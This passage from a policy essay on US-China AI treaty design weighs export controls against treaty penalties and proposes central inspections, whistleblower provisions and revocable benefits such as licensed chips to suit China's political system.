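Export controls and treaty penalties can both deprive China of chips, but they create different incentives. A state can avoid a treaty penalty by keeping the rules, or end one by complying again. The November rule, by contrast, restricts Chinese companies whether or not they test their models carefully. According to CNA, Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. That offer depends on the age of the chips, not on what China does about safety.

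A penalty deters violations only to the extent that violators are more likely to suffer it than states that comply. Suppose the best chips are worth $40 billion a year to China. A treaty might supply them to members in good standing, with an 80% chance that a violator loses them and a 5% chance that a compliant state does. Breaking the rules would then cost China an expected $30 billion a year compared with complying. If the United States withholds the chips whether or not China complies, both chances are 100%, and the threat of losing them does not deter violations.

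A state that imposes export controls on a rival also benefits from them, so the rival has good reason to suspect that the controls will continue whatever it does. American companies gain when Chinese ones fall behind, much as domestic manufacturers gain from a tariff.

Export controls can still prepare the way for an agreement. They slow purchases of chips that inspectors would later have to find, and they give the United States something to offer. It could license better chips to China in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them, and stop deliveries if China refused access. Scher and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries while governments prepare a treaty. So far, the United States has kept export controls separate from safety talks, as it did in Bessent's September proposal. That may have made the incident channel easier to agree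 on, but it leaves the most valuable thing the United States could offer out of the safety talks.

### Fitting a treaty to China's political system

Some treaty proposals assume institutions that China doesn't have. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for national AI regulators with adequate independence from political decision-making. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party, and an agency that tried to close a politically favoured AI company might fail. A clause requiring independence would then have no practical effect. It would be more useful to require things that outsiders can check, such as competent staff, complete records and access for inspectors. China's civil nuclear industry works roughly like this, with IAEA inspections alongside agencies under party control.

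China's central government could also sign in good faith and still fail to control local officials. Those officials advance their careers partly through economic growth. During the campaign against smog that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported pollution or disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city that hosts a leading AI company would have a similar motive to delay an inspection or warn the company about it. A treaty could therefore require central inspectors, with foreign experts working beside them. Negotiators could describe this as technical help, which would be easier to accept than a clause openly expressing distrust of local officials.

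Scher and colleagues propose asylum for whistleblowers who report violations and for their families. They acknowledge that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to defect. The Chinese government could easily see asylum the same way, so the asylum provision may be among the first parts of the draft it would reject.

A new American president could also abandon the agreement, and the government might have to compensate private owners for any chips it took over. Negotiators would be naive to assume that American regulators are safe from political pressure, given how easily Trump dismissed the inspectors general.

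A treaty's terms have to suit China's aims as well as its institutions. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber. Neither man speaks for Xi, but their position would allow the reporting duties that Triolo says the incident channel needs. It would conflict directly with a halt lasting decades.

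### Benefits that a violator could lose

Threats alone are a weak basis for a lasting agreement, because a state that gets nothing from the agreement will look for a way out as soon as the threats weaken. China's growing chip industry could weaken the threats sooner. An agreement that also gave its members something valuable would be worth keeping even after the threats weakened.

In Aarne and Petrie's race model, a state needed a 56% chance of winning to make defection worthwhile when winning was worth twice as much as cooperating. If shared benefits made cooperation worth 30% more, the state would need a 72% chance. The benefits would matter most for the leading state, which is the most likely to stay out.

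Governments could offer countries that join an agreement access to safe models, permission to buy chips, or part of the profits from a very powerful AI that several countries had judged safe. In MIRI's draft agreement, only members can buy and run large numbers of AI chips without expecting the others to respond. This might be enough to persuade a small country to join. The United States and China already have such chips, so they would need other gains, such as lower spending on the AI race or a smaller risk that the other side's AI project goes wrong.

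Benefits work better as a means of enforcement if they can be withdrawn after a breach. If the United States gave China a copy of an advanced model, it couldn't take the copy back, and China might use it to catch up. If China instead used the model through servers in a third country, the operator could end its access the same day. Chips with licences that need regular renewal have the same advantage. But China would be relying on something it could lose in any dispute, so it would probably keep building its own chips and models as insurance.
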